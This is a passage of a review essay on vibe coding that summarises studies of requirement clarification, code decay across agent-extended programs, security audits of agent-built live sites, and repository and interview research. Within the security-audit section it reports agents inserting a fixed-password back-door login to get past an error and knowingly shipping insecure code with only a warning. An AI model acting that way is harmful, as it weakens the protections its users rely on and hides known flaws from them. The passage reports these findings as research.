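The clinic's owner won't be able to answer some questions because of how the agent words them. If it asks whether to prevent double bookings with a database lock or a uniqueness constraint, she won't know. Both are standard methods and either would probably work, so the agent should choose. But she can decide what the second patient sees, such as the next free time or a place on the waiting list.

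She may understand a question and still not know the answer. The law probably determines how long the clinic must keep its records, and she would have to look that up or ask an adviser. The agent can keep everything for now, since it can delete records later but cannot restore them, and leave a note that someone has to check the required period. Other answers will emerge only once patients start booking, as Brooks would expect.

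Pressing her for an answer can make matters worse. If the agent insists on a maximum appointment length and she types 15 minutes just to move on, a weak default becomes a stated requirement, and a developer who finds it in the chat log will think she had a reason for it. An agent can avoid this by offering "not sure, you choose" as an answer and recording when she picks that option. The next person can then see that the value was an assumption and change it freely.

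The lower scores with vague users in ReqClarifyBench suggest that questions help least when a request is likely to have the most gaps.

### A list that nobody reads

A list of assumptions avoids some of these difficulties because the owner only has to recognise a wrong assumption, rather than produce an answer herself. She would object at once to "Patients can cancel up to the minute their visit starts", for example. But she has to read the list, and people who build software by describing it have often chosen to do so because they don't want to study the details. She may be no more likely to read sixty assumptions at the end of a long reply than to read the code.

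The experiments above tested questions, so they don't show how many people read lists of assumptions or how many mistakes readers catch. The rule for questions gives some guidance on length. An agent could put the three or four assumptions with the largest expected loss in its reply, such as who can see patients' records and whether cancelling is free, and move the rest, such as the choice of typeface, to a file. The list can only include choices the agent identified, so a model that finds only one reading of the request will leave out the assumption that most needs checking.

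A list of assumptions that the owner never reads can't prevent the first wrong default, but it can still help other people. The receptionist might read it and notice that the app can't book two children together. If the agent saves the list in the project, later developers can also see which choices were only defaults.

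## Experiments on changing the code afterwards

A list of assumptions saved with the clinic's app is useful later only if it helps the next agent or developer make better changes. Parnas and Clements would expect it to help, at least when a change depends on a reason the code doesn't show, such as the insurer's rule behind the 15-minute limit. Practitioners who say an agent can reread the code whenever it needs to would expect little difference. Researchers can test part of this by giving an agent or developer a program without its history and seeing how well they change it.

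### Programs that agents keep extending

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on writing 36 programs that grow in stages, called checkpoints. Each program has three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new description and the code it wrote earlier, but not the conversation in which it wrote that code. The descriptions cover only outward behaviour, such as commands and their output, so the agent chooses the internal structure itself and has to build on that choice later.

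One of the programs searches source code. At the first checkpoint it handles only Python files and simple text patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns that follow the grammar of the code, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version has a lot to rewrite at the second and fifth checkpoints. Nobody tells it at the start that more languages are coming, just as the clinic's owner may not mention plans for a second branch.

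Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline in the code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in functions that are already complicated, a function being a named block of code that does one job. They first give each function f a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

SLOC(f) is the number of lines of code in the function. CC(f) is its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through it and goes up by one with each decision, such as an "if". Erosion is the total mass of the functions with a CC above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. For example, a booking function with a CC of 16 and 100 lines has a mass of 160. Ten functions, each with a CC of 2 and 16 lines, have a mass of 8 each, or 80 together. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 160/240, or 0.67.

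Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns for wasteful code. Lines that do both count once.

Erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agent repeated the same pair of branches for each of the program's seven user-set options instead of writing the logic once.

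Averaged over all checkpoints, the agents' code had an erosion of 0.68 and a verbosity of 0.44, compared with averages of 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. That comparison is rough, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a step in a project's history can be any size. Erosion also rose in 53% of the open-source projects.

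The researchers tried two prompts that might slow the decline. One listed wasteful habits to avoid, and the other required the agent to write a plan before any code. With the list of habits, the code of three GPT models was 28% to 36% less verbose and 34% to 58% less eroded than with the plain instruction. But the code usually kept getting worse at about the same rate from this better start. The only exception was GPT 5.4, whose code ended up better than it began when the model was given the list of habits. The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12%, and slightly fewer checkpoints passed all their tests.

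The plan may look like a test of written records, but it is a weak one, because a plan need not contain any reasons.

### Whether the next change works

The clinic's owner will notice if a change to her app fails or costs more than the last one, but she will never see the erosion itself.

Orlanski and colleagues count a checkpoint as strictly solved if the program passes every test for that checkpoint and for all earlier ones. The best model in the paper, GPT 5.5, strictly solved 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). No model completed any of the 36 programs without an error. Newer models have barely improved the strict score. The highest on the November 2026 leaderboard of *SlopCode Bench*, run by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, is GPT-6 Astra's, at 32 checkpoints (16.3%). Astra's code has a verbosity of 0.16, lower than the average open-source project's, but its erosion is still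 high, at 0.56.

Agents usually fail on the new feature itself, so most of these failures don't come from an inability to work with their own old code. Even when the earlier checkpoints' tests don't count, the best score is 28% in the paper and 32% on the leaderboard. Many of the hidden tests concern unusual cases that the description never spells out, so the scores are partly another measure of missing requirements. On the core tests, which cover only what the description states or shows, the best models solved 67% of checkpoints in the paper and 74% on the leaderboard.

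The core score falls as the programs grow, from 65% at the first checkpoint to 36% at the last. Poorly structured old code may be responsible, or the later checkpoints may just be harder. For example, searching by grammar is harder than searching for a word. Separating the two explanations would require some agents to start a late checkpoint from clean code. Orlanski and colleagues ruled that out because they wanted agents to build on their own earlier decisions.

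Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.02) and only a weak correlation with the next checkpoint's cost (0.17). Program length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. On this evidence, an agent can usually work with badly organised code, and its next change becomes more expensive mainly because there is more code.

### Sixty changes without a memory

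A second experiment made many more changes, each much smaller. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 make sixty successive changes to PetClinic, a demonstration app. All the changes concerned one endpoint, an address where the app accepts requests from other programs, in this case to add a new pet owner to its records. Each change added or revised a rule, such as how to store a phone number or when to reject a duplicate.

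The agent made each change in a fresh session, with no record of the earlier ones, so it had to learn what it needed from the code. Sagenschneider used two versions of the app. One is built on Spring, a popular Java framework, and new rules go into an existing block of code. The other is built on OfficeFloor, where each new rule is a small function connected to a chain of others. For each version, he compared the request alone with four attempts to improve the code's structure, such as adding a paragraph that asked for well-organised code or having a second agent review every change. He ran each combination ten times, for a total of 6,000 changes.

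The agent implemented the new rule correctly in over 99% of cases. The success rate stayed high as the history grew longer, averaging between 98% and 100% over changes 49 to 60 in every combination.

Strict correctness, which also requires every earlier rule to keep working, was far lower. With the bare request, the app passed all its tests at 27% of the last twelve checkpoints in the Spring version and 33% in the OfficeFloor version. The attempts to improve the structure lowered strict correctness in seven of eight comparisons, to as low as 3%. The reviewing agent looked for structural problems, and the apps it reviewed had more broken rules than those built from the bare request.

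A small error rate is enough to produce such results. If each change has a 2% chance of permanently breaking some rule, the chance that everything still works after sixty changes is 0.98^60, or about 30%. The runs also varied widely around the averages. Of the twenty runs with the bare request, six had something broken at each of the last twelve checkpoints, while four passed all their tests at least 80% of the time.

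These results are partial evidence that, for requests like these, code alone can contain enough information for an agent to make the next change. If the agent had needed the history, it should have done worse at change 55 than at change 5, because by then it was missing far more of it.

However, each request described the new behaviour, so the agent could usually satisfy it without knowing why any older rule existed. The clinic's request for half-hour appointments is different, because the right change depends on where the limit came from. The agents also had slightly more than the code to work from, because each version of the app included a short guide, written by a person, that stayed the same at every change. The OfficeFloor guide told the agent in some detail how to structure its work.

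Sagenschneider also measured how much a newcomer can learn from the code by giving the finished app to a fresh agent and asking it to list the rules. On average, the agent recovered between about 55% and 69% of them, depending on the combination. An agent that overlooks a third of the rules could easily break one now and then, but the study did not check whether the overlooked rules were the ones that broke, and Sagenschneider says the measure may be weak. The agents never saw the tests that scored them. A list of the sixty rules, or a set of tests they could run, might have prevented much of the damage.

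A record of reasons might also have helped in one case, where a hidden test required the app to accept a new owner whom it had to reject under an earlier rule. An agent that followed the earlier rule failed the test. In a real clinic, a developer who met the same conflict would want to know what the earlier rule was for. Sagenschneider judged this test and one other unfair, and without them strict correctness with the bare request rises to 30% and 39%.

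Sagenschneider created OfficeFloor, still maintains it, and is considering a future project based on it. He also chose which measures to report. These are reasons to be careful with his comparison of the two frameworks until somebody else repeats it. The findings about new and earlier rules hold for both frameworks, and some of his other results favour the competing framework, Spring. Changes to the Spring version were on average 15 cents cheaper and 48 seconds faster. The study covers one model and one endpoint of one small app.

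When only the newest request counts, the score is 99% here and about 30% in SlopCodeBench, mostly because the steps here were smaller. Sagenschneider's agents added one rule at a time, while a SlopCodeBench checkpoint can add three programming languages. The starting point may also matter. PetClinic was an orderly app before the first change, and after sixty changes with the bare request its erosion was still only about 0.1. So an owner whose app has a clear structure may be able to request small changes for a long time without the code becoming tangled, but she would still need a way to find out when a new change breaks an earlier rule.

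### Breakage that does not show on the screen

Both benchmarks rely on automatic tests, which a person building by conversation usually doesn't have. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, studied what goes wrong in that situation by building more than 15 applications step by step with five tools: Claude, Cline, Cursor, Replit and v0. The researchers wrote down every failure they saw, several hundred in all, and sorted them into nine patterns.

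Three of the patterns are most relevant to later changes. The tools repeated code instead of sharing it, so changing one password might require the same edit in several places. In larger projects, they edited the wrong part or didn't make a change everywhere it was needed, and they made more mistakes as the number of files grew. They also mishandled information that several parts of an app share. In a to-do list, for instance, dragging one task below another left the list in the wrong order.

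The other patterns were layouts that did not match the request, wrong business rules, database errors, failed connections to outside services, security holes and poor error handling. In its introduction to the series, DAPLab calls error handling and business rules the most serious and common problems, because the app often appears to run normally. One shop was supposed to take 10% off orders above $40, but the tool took 10% off each item over $40. A customer with five $10 items would get no discount, but an owner testing the shop with a single $50 item would see the correct price.

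Another app had a button meant to summarise a journal entry. The tool had used a made-up key for an outside service, so the request failed and the app displayed a stock sentence about having had a good day.

DAPLab attributes many of these failures to the user describing what is on the screen while the agent works on the code. Written requirements could narrow that gap, but the researchers did not compare apps built with and without them. They also don't say how often each pattern occurred or how fast mistakes increased with the number of files, and a bigger app has more places for something to go wrong anyway. They tested the tools in November 2025, so their findings are a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how common they are a year later.

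### Developers who take over the code

A human developer who inherits an app may have a harder time than an agent, since people read more slowly. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI help takes longer to extend. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application. Those who liked working with AI used it and the others did not, which produced 39 solutions with AI help and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 different developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. The median time to extend the code was 136 minutes for code written with AI help and 173 minutes for code written without it, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56). The data are compatible with both a saving of 90 minutes and a loss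 of 38. The quality of the finished code did not differ significantly.

The experiment was too small to rule out a medium-sized effect. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 developers in the second phase, and with 75 they had only a 57% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers had to replace many of the recorded times with people's own estimates. The measure of quality comes from CodeScene, the company where Borg works.

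The result is reassuring about a kind of AI use that differs from vibe coding. The participants worked in late 2024, mostly with code completion and chat, and none handed the whole task to an agent. One participant who came close added 10,788 lines, while the most anyone added without AI was 660. About 90% of those 10,788 lines were comments, tests and a styling library, and the solution received the second-highest quality score in its phase. An average quality score doesn't reflect how much code the next developer has to look through, and in SlopCodeBench the amount of code was the better predictor of cost.

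The more important limit for the question of written reasons is that everyone in the second phase took over a stranger's work. Borg and colleagues varied how the first developer wrote the code, but not what explanation came with it. If developers who work by hand also leave out their reasons, as the older studies at Microsoft suggest, both groups may have lacked the same information. One developer in the second phase complained about a different gap: "finding no to very few tests, specially unit tests, is somewhat frustrating".

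### What programmers learn when AI helps

Someone who changes code they had an AI build might remember enough to manage without notes, but how much people remember seems to depend on how they used the AI.

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers, most of them junior, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full correct answer on request. Afterwards, without AI, all of them took a 14-question quiz about reading code, finding errors and the ideas they had just used.

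According to Anthropic, where the study was done, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not significant, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

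The researchers watched the screen recordings and grouped the people who used AI by how they worked. The four who left all the coding to the assistant were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, but averaged only 39% on the quiz. Two people also had the assistant write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and averaged 86%. Seven people asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or able. Still, the results suggest that a few minutes of questions can prevent some of the loss of understanding that Storey calls cognitive debt.

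The four who delegated everything worked most like vibe coders. A developer who builds the clinic's app that way may be little better prepared to repair it than a stranger. But participants took the quiz minutes after the task, and it tested knowledge of a library, not of a system's purpose. Shen and Tamkin did not ask anyone to return a month later and change the program. Little can be inferred from the trial about the clinic's owner, who was never going to write the code by hand and would ask an agent to make the repair.

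### Keeping a project on course

*Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 experiments, with 737 participants, that compared people and AI models in the role of deciding what the next change should be.

The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal, such as a cat or a giraffe, by writing code that draws it. In each round, an instructor compared the target picture with the current drawing and described in ordinary language what to change. GPT-5 then wrote the new code, and a selector chose whether to keep the new drawing or go back to the previous one. This continued for 15 rounds, and other people rated how closely the drawings resembled the target.

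After the first round, drawings guided by people and drawings guided by GPT-5 were about equally good. By the last round, those guided by people had improved by 23% and those guided by GPT-5 had got worse. People's instructions averaged 18 words and named something to fix, while GPT-5's averaged 755 words and described the whole animal in detail. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words did not stop the decline, so length was not the main problem.

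People helped most when they gave the instructions. When a person gave instructions and GPT-5 chose between drawings, the results were about as good as when people did both. Reversing the roles gave worse results, though still better than GPT-5 alone. When people and GPT-5 took turns at both jobs, the drawings were better the more turns people took.

Hu and colleagues made one comparison that is relevant to written records, although they designed it for another purpose. In the main experiment, different people took turns on the same drawing. In a smaller one, ten people each did all 15 rounds alone, so they could remember what they had tried and why. Their drawings were about as good as those made by people taking turns. Remembering the history gave no visible advantage, presumably because participants could always look at the target picture to see what was still wrong.

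The clinic has no target picture. Its owner can see that the calendar looks untidy, but a newcomer cannot tell from the screen that the insurer forbids long visits. A complete written specification would partly serve the same purpose as the picture. The AI instructors performed weakly, but Hu and colleagues tested models from 2025 on a simple drawing task, and Claude Opus 4.5 already came closer to human performance than GPT-5 did.

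### The experiment that is missing

These studies varied the prompt, the framework, the use of AI and the person giving instructions. None compared a group given a record of the design reasons with a group working without one. Few other experiments have varied the written record, although some have tested context files and architecture documents.

So these experiments don't show that missing reasons caused the changes that went badly. The good results don't show that reasons are unnecessary either, because most changes don't depend on them. Suppose one change in twenty depends on an unrecorded reason, and an agent without the record gets half of those wrong. A perfect record would then raise the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. In SlopCodeBench that is about five checkpoints out of 196, which would be hard to tell from chance. The record could still be worth having if one of those five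 changes would otherwise have put the clinic in breach of its contract with the insurer.

The experiments do support protecting earlier requirements. Sagenschneider's agents rarely failed to add a new rule, but they often left an old one broken. A test run after every change would reveal the broken rule, even if nobody knew the reason for it. The case for writing down reasons rests mainly on theory and on the older studies of developers who couldn't find them.

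A direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could take one version of the clinic's app, with its 15-minute limit, and ask many agents to allow half-hour appointments. Some agents would get a note saying that the insurer forbids longer visits, others would get a note saying that the limit was only a default, and the rest would get no note. The researchers could then count how often each group broke the insurer's rule, kept a pointless limit or stopped to ask the owner. Since all the agents would have the same code, those without a note could only guess or ask. The test would show which they do, and whether the other agents read and act on their notes.

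## Measurements of deployed applications and repositories

In experiments, researchers can withhold a requirement or a record on purpose, but the test projects have no real owners or visitors. Published software has both, but it usually comes without the original prompts, so researchers can find its faults more easily than they can explain them.

### Finding applications that agents built

Vibe-coded apps aren't labelled as such, so Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched GitHub for traces left by two tools, such as Claude Code's settings folder and a line in Lovable's web pages that names Lovable as the author. They found 74,800 repositories, each containing a project's code and its history. Removing tutorials, very small projects and those with almost no documentation left 38,078. They then kept only the 9,041 projects in which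 an agent had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines of code.

The last step relies on agents signing their commits, for example with "Generated with Claude Code". The sample therefore misses people who turn the signature off, and it counts hand-edited code as AI-written if the agent commits it. The signature also doesn't show whether anybody read the code, so some of these projects may not be vibe coding in the strict sense.

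The typical project had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files and took about eight days from first commit to last. Of the 9,041 projects, 96% were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. Deng and colleagues picked 200 of the 984 at random for a security audit.

### Flaws in 200 live sites

Two AI agents each audited every application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time, and produced 11,150 reports in total. Merging reports of the same flaw left 2,125 candidates. Another agent checked whether an outsider could reach each weak point and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then examined every remaining case and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

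The audit probably missed few flaws. Two security researchers who had not seen the reports examined 20 of the projects and found no new ones, and the auditors detected about 96% of the known flaws in a practice application.

Of the 200 sites, 182 (91%) had at least one exploitable flaw, and the typical affected site had six. The researchers rated 18% of the flaws critical and 47% high in severity. Applications of up to 5,000 lines had about two flaws each, and those of more than 20,000 lines had about twelve, though the larger applications had fewer flaws per line.

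With 200 sites, the 91% figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. That margin applies only to sites whose owners published both the code and a working link. The sample excludes companies that keep their code private, and it may well exclude the clinic's owner too.

The figure also doesn't show that agents write less secure sites than people do. Deng and colleagues cite data from OWASP, an organisation that tracks web security, in which about 4% of applications have access control flaws, compared with 64% of the vibe-coded sites. But they warn against comparing the numbers directly, because OWASP's data come from different applications and methods. A fair comparison would put 200 small hand-written sites through the same audit, and the four AI auditors might find many flaws in those too.

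*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) had similar results in a much smaller check. It ran one AI security scanner on seven early vibe-coded products and found passwords or keys written into the code, as well as missing login checks.

### Unstated rules and ordinary coding errors

Deng and colleagues also assigned a cause to each of the 1,186 flaws.

| Cause | Flaws | Share | An example from the sites |
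|---|---|---|---|
| Security rule that the request did not state | 658 | 55.5% | The site copies text from another service into its own page without making it safe |
| Design meant for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% | An "encryption" function only re-encodes login tokens, which anyone can reverse |
| Protection added in one place only | 110 | 9.3% | A new access check covers new features but not 11 older ones |
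| Repair that weakened security | 100 | 8.4% | A back-door login with a fixed password gets round a login error |
| Task left to the user | 72 | 6.1% | Backups containing user data end up in a public repository |
| Unfinished work that nobody completed | 50 | 4.2% | The login page accepts any password |
| Invented technical fact | 13 | 1.1% | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist |
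| Insecure instruction | 9 | 0.8% | A project guide asks for a Caesar cipher to protect a secret key |

The first row is weaker evidence than it appears that unstated requirements are the main problem. Deng and colleagues worked from the code, its comments and its history, and generally did not have the owners' chats. A flaw could therefore have ended up in this row even if the owner had stated the rule and the agent ignored it.

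The row also mixes rules that apply to every website with rules that depend on the owner, such as what a receptionist may read. Any competent programmer makes outside text safe before showing it on a page, so failing to do so is an ordinary coding error.

The study doesn't count these separately, but its breakdown of all flaws by technical type gives a rough idea. Access control, which covers who may read or change a record, was the largest type, with 339 flaws (29%), nearly four in five of them critical or high in severity. Injection, in which a site treats a visitor's text as a command or as part of its own code, accounted for 199 flaws (17%) and affected 54% of sites. Most injection flaws are coding errors in the usual sense.

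Even 29% is too high an estimate of how much the owners needed to say. A server that releases any patient's record without checking who is asking breaks a rule that would apply at every clinic, so the agent could have supplied that rule itself. Writing the rule down would still have been useful, because someone could then have tested it with two accounts. Three-quarters of the access-control flaws were in server code, where an owner trying out her own site is unlikely to notice them.

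In some cases, the agent had noted the problem in a code comment. On the site that accepted any password, it had written beside the login code that the password check still had to be added. It had marked the code that re-encoded tokens as being for a demo. Nobody acted on either comment before the site went live.

### Whether newer agents repeat the flaws

The sites were built with whatever models their owners used, so Deng and colleagues also tested newer models. They chose 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They ran each task three times with each of eight set-ups, for 1,680 runs in total.

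With a short, non-expert prompt and GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, the flaw came back in 26% of runs. The rate was 40% with a weaker model in the same family and 26% with a stronger one. Asking for code that was "ready for production" reduced the rate to 11%, and adding a set of security instructions to the harness reduced it to 12%. For flaws the researchers had traced to unstated rules, asking for production-ready code reduced the rate from 24% to 6%. As in the tests by Wu and colleagues, a general reminder was often enough to prevent the flaw.

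A longer prompt with detailed technical instructions instead raised the overall rate to 46%. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed those instructions literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. An owner who copies technical details she doesn't understand into her prompt may therefore get a less secure site than one who writes a single plain sentence.

The 26% does not by itself show progress, even though three-quarters of the flaws did not return. Each of the 70 flaws had already occurred once, and agents vary from run to run. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and set-up, three identical attempts gave mixed results. Rerunning the original models would probably have removed some of the flaws too, but the study did not try that.

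In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back, the agent identified the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often adding a warning or a comment instead of fixing it.

### Projects before and after they adopt Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to see how AI tools change a project over time. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. It compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file, used the same programming languages and had been about as active in the previous six months.

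Their method is difference-in-differences. Suppose a project has 100 warnings from a code scanner before it adopts Cursor and 150 some months later. Part of that rise might have happened anyway. If similar projects without Cursor went from 100 to 115 over the same period, the estimated effect of Cursor is 150/115, or about 30% more warnings than expected. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed at the same rate without Cursor. Nobody can observe that, but it is more believable because the two groups followed similar paths before adoption.

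Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the month they adopted Cursor, but the increase was gone after two months. On average, warnings rose by 30%, and complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%. Both remained high throughout the six months the researchers tracked.

Much of this comes from having more code. In a second model that accounts for the size of the codebase, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings, though the code was still about 9% more complex than code in similar projects.

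He and colleagues also estimate that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the following month by about 65%. By their calculation, complexity would have to triple to cancel the gain from Cursor, and it rose by far less, so complexity alone does not explain why the speed-up faded. They suspect that many developers also grew frustrated and stopped using the tool. Projects did produce more code in months when somebody was still editing the Cursor settings. The fading speed-up is therefore weak evidence that tangled code slows people down. In SlopCodeBench, the benchmark of programs that grow in stages, poorly organised code had hardly any relation to whether an agent's next change worked.

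*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, studies agents that submit whole code changes by themselves. It covers 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool and 117 that had used an AI editor before adopting an agent. Most of the projects adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025. The table gives average changes after adoption.

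| Study and group | Lines added per month | Scanner warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Cursor | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, agent as first AI tool | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, AI editor used earlier | −6% (could be chance) | +19% (could be chance) | +43% |

In projects that had no AI editor before the agent, the extra output lasted for at least six months. Complexity rose in both groups, but in projects that already had an AI editor, it was above the comparison group's level two months before they adopted the agent, so some of their rise may have another cause.

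Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed these projects by whether they contained instructions for AI tools, such as a context file. Among those where the agent came first, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them. Teams that write instructions may be more careful overall, and the researchers present the result as a hypothesis for others to test. In a separate group of company projects, 74% of the files for AI tools had not changed since they were first saved, so many could be out of date.

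These studies measure what changed after existing projects adopted a tool. They can't show how people used it or whether anyone reviewed its code, and some of the comparison projects probably used AI without leaving a trace. The tools also date from 2024 and 2025. Agents in late 2026 may write simpler code, or they may write so much more code that total complexity still rises.

### Architecture in established Java projects

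Functions can become more complex without the overall structure getting worse. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, examined structure directly, using the same kind of comparison. They followed 74 Java projects that adopted AI agents and 77 similar ones that did not, from six months before adoption to six months after.

They counted architectural smells, which are patterns in how a program's parts depend on one another that tend to make it harder to change. In a circular dependency, for example, the calendar and billing code need each other, so a developer can't change either alone. The other patterns were oversized parts, parts connected to too many others, and parts that rely on less stable ones.

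The number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% after adoption, but Larsen and Moghaddam show that this does not mean AI improved the architecture. The number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%, p = 0.82), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. A project with 300 smells in 100,000 lines has three per thousand. If it grows to 112,800 lines and still has 300 smells, the rate falls to about 2.7 without anyone fixing a smell.

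The extra code did not bring a clear increase in structural problems, but the data are compatible with anything from an 8% fall in the number of smells to an 11% rise. The analysis tool also failed completely on 24 projects, mostly very large ones, so the results exclude them. Six months may also be too short for structural problems to build up.

The result is weak evidence about one-prompt projects because these programs were about six years old on average, so agents were adding to an architecture that people had already designed. When an agent creates the whole clinic app, it chooses the structure itself. Smells also don't show the reasons for a design or whether it suits its purpose. If the clinic's app enforces its privacy rule only in the web page, the dependencies between its parts may still be tidy.

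### How much reasoning the project history keeps

Anyone who later wants to know why the code was written the way it was may look at its history. Each commit has a short message. In shared projects, developers often group commits into a pull request, which describes a proposed change and lets others review it before merging it into the main code.

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used a trained classifier to label 2,823 commit messages from agents' security-related pull requests. It labeled 70% as giving both what had changed and why. The share was 80% for the agent Devin, but only 31% for OpenAI's Codex. An earlier study they cite found that about 44% of human messages left out one or the other, so agents appear to explain their changes at least as often as people do.

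That comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. A security fix usually has an obvious reason, such as preventing an attack, but a 15-minute appointment limit does not. The classifier also checks only whether a message contains a reason, which may be a guess. The message-writing tool described in *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (2026), for example, starts with the most plausible explanation of a change and refines it using the project's issue reports. An agent that has talked with the owner can use that conversation as a better source.

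Other studies measure how closely a description matches the code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found a close match for agents' pull requests. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Agents were slightly better at describing single commits, and people were slightly better at summarising whole pull requests. But a high score shows only that a description is accurate about what changed, and the description may not say why.

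Pham and Ghaleb also found that developers or agents later removed 7.3% of the functions and classes (bundles of related functions and data) that agents added, compared with 4.1% of those that people added. The removed ones typically lasted three days if an agent wrote them and 34 days if a person did. Agents did more work on tests and documentation, which change often, so these differences don't necessarily mean that their code was worse.

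### Whether reviewers ask for the reasons

A reviewer can put a missing reason on record by asking for it, but many pull requests receive no review comments. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 pull requests that agents wrote and projects accepted, and only 1,501 of them (22%) had any review comments. An earlier study, cited in Farrag's *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found that the typical pull request had no comments on its code, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

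When reviewers do comment, they often discuss whether the code works. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026), 38.5% of 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests concerned correct behaviour or features, and 2.9% concerned security. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers tried to understand or clarify a developer's intent more often than AI reviewers did. A project that uses an agent to review its code may therefore get fewer questions about intent.

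Reviewers also supply knowledge that is missing from the change itself. Farrag checked 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests for references to existing code that the change had not touched. One reviewer told an agent that its documentation should give more prominence to a more commonly used function. Farrag found such references in about 6.5% of comments, but the method misses many, so the true share is probably higher. Comments on human pull requests in the same projects showed a similar pattern, so agents are not clearly worse than people at knowing what else a project contains.

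*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that agent-written pull requests rejected for poor design often included no explanation of that design. Reviewers had to work out the logic themselves, and may have rejected some sound solutions as a result.

All of this evidence comes from shared projects, where a second person can object, but the clinic's owner has no reviewer unless she hires one.

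People who reject pull requests from coding agents often don't record why. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible explanation for 33% of the rejections it examined. An agent that later searches the project's history could see that the idea was rejected but not why, and might propose it again.

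## Interviews and surveys of people who build this way

A project's history can show that nobody recorded a reason for a design decision, but it rarely shows whether anyone had one. Researchers can sometimes find out by watching people build software or asking them about it. They can also see how people discover what they want and how closely they examine the AI's output.

### Thinking aloud on camera

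Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed about eight and a half hours of video of people building software with AI while talking through their work. In March and April 2025 they searched YouTube and the livestreaming site Twitch for sessions whose makers called them vibe coding. From 35 candidates they chose five videos of long, realistic sessions. One project was a site that helps international students apply for jobs. Everyone in the five videos could already program.

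The participants all started with a goal, and their ideas grew once they saw something run. One programmer realised that his chat app needed a stop button only when he tested it. Another deleted a statistic that the AI had added unasked and noticed that the login button was missing. Brooks would have expected this, though both discoveries were about things visible on the screen.

An early default can also be hard to remove. In a session outside the final five, someone building a currency app asked for historical exchange rates, meaning rates over a range of dates. The AI built a feature that looked up a single date, and the user accepted it. Later the user explicitly asked for a range in another part of the app, and the new code again fetched only one date. Sarkar and Drosos call this context momentum, because earlier prompts and results push later code in the same direction. The user blamed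 the first feature for the second mistake, but nobody tested that explanation.

The programmers rarely read code line by line. They glanced at the colours that mark added and deleted lines, looked for a familiar function name and moved on. One accepted a large set of changes within two seconds. Sarkar and Drosos conclude that programmers still need their expertise but use it differently, to manage the information the AI works from, judge its output and decide when to take over. When one app showed a blank screen, its maker opened the browser's error log and quickly identified the error, whereas the clinic's owner would see only the blank screen.

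### How trust and code reading change the prompts

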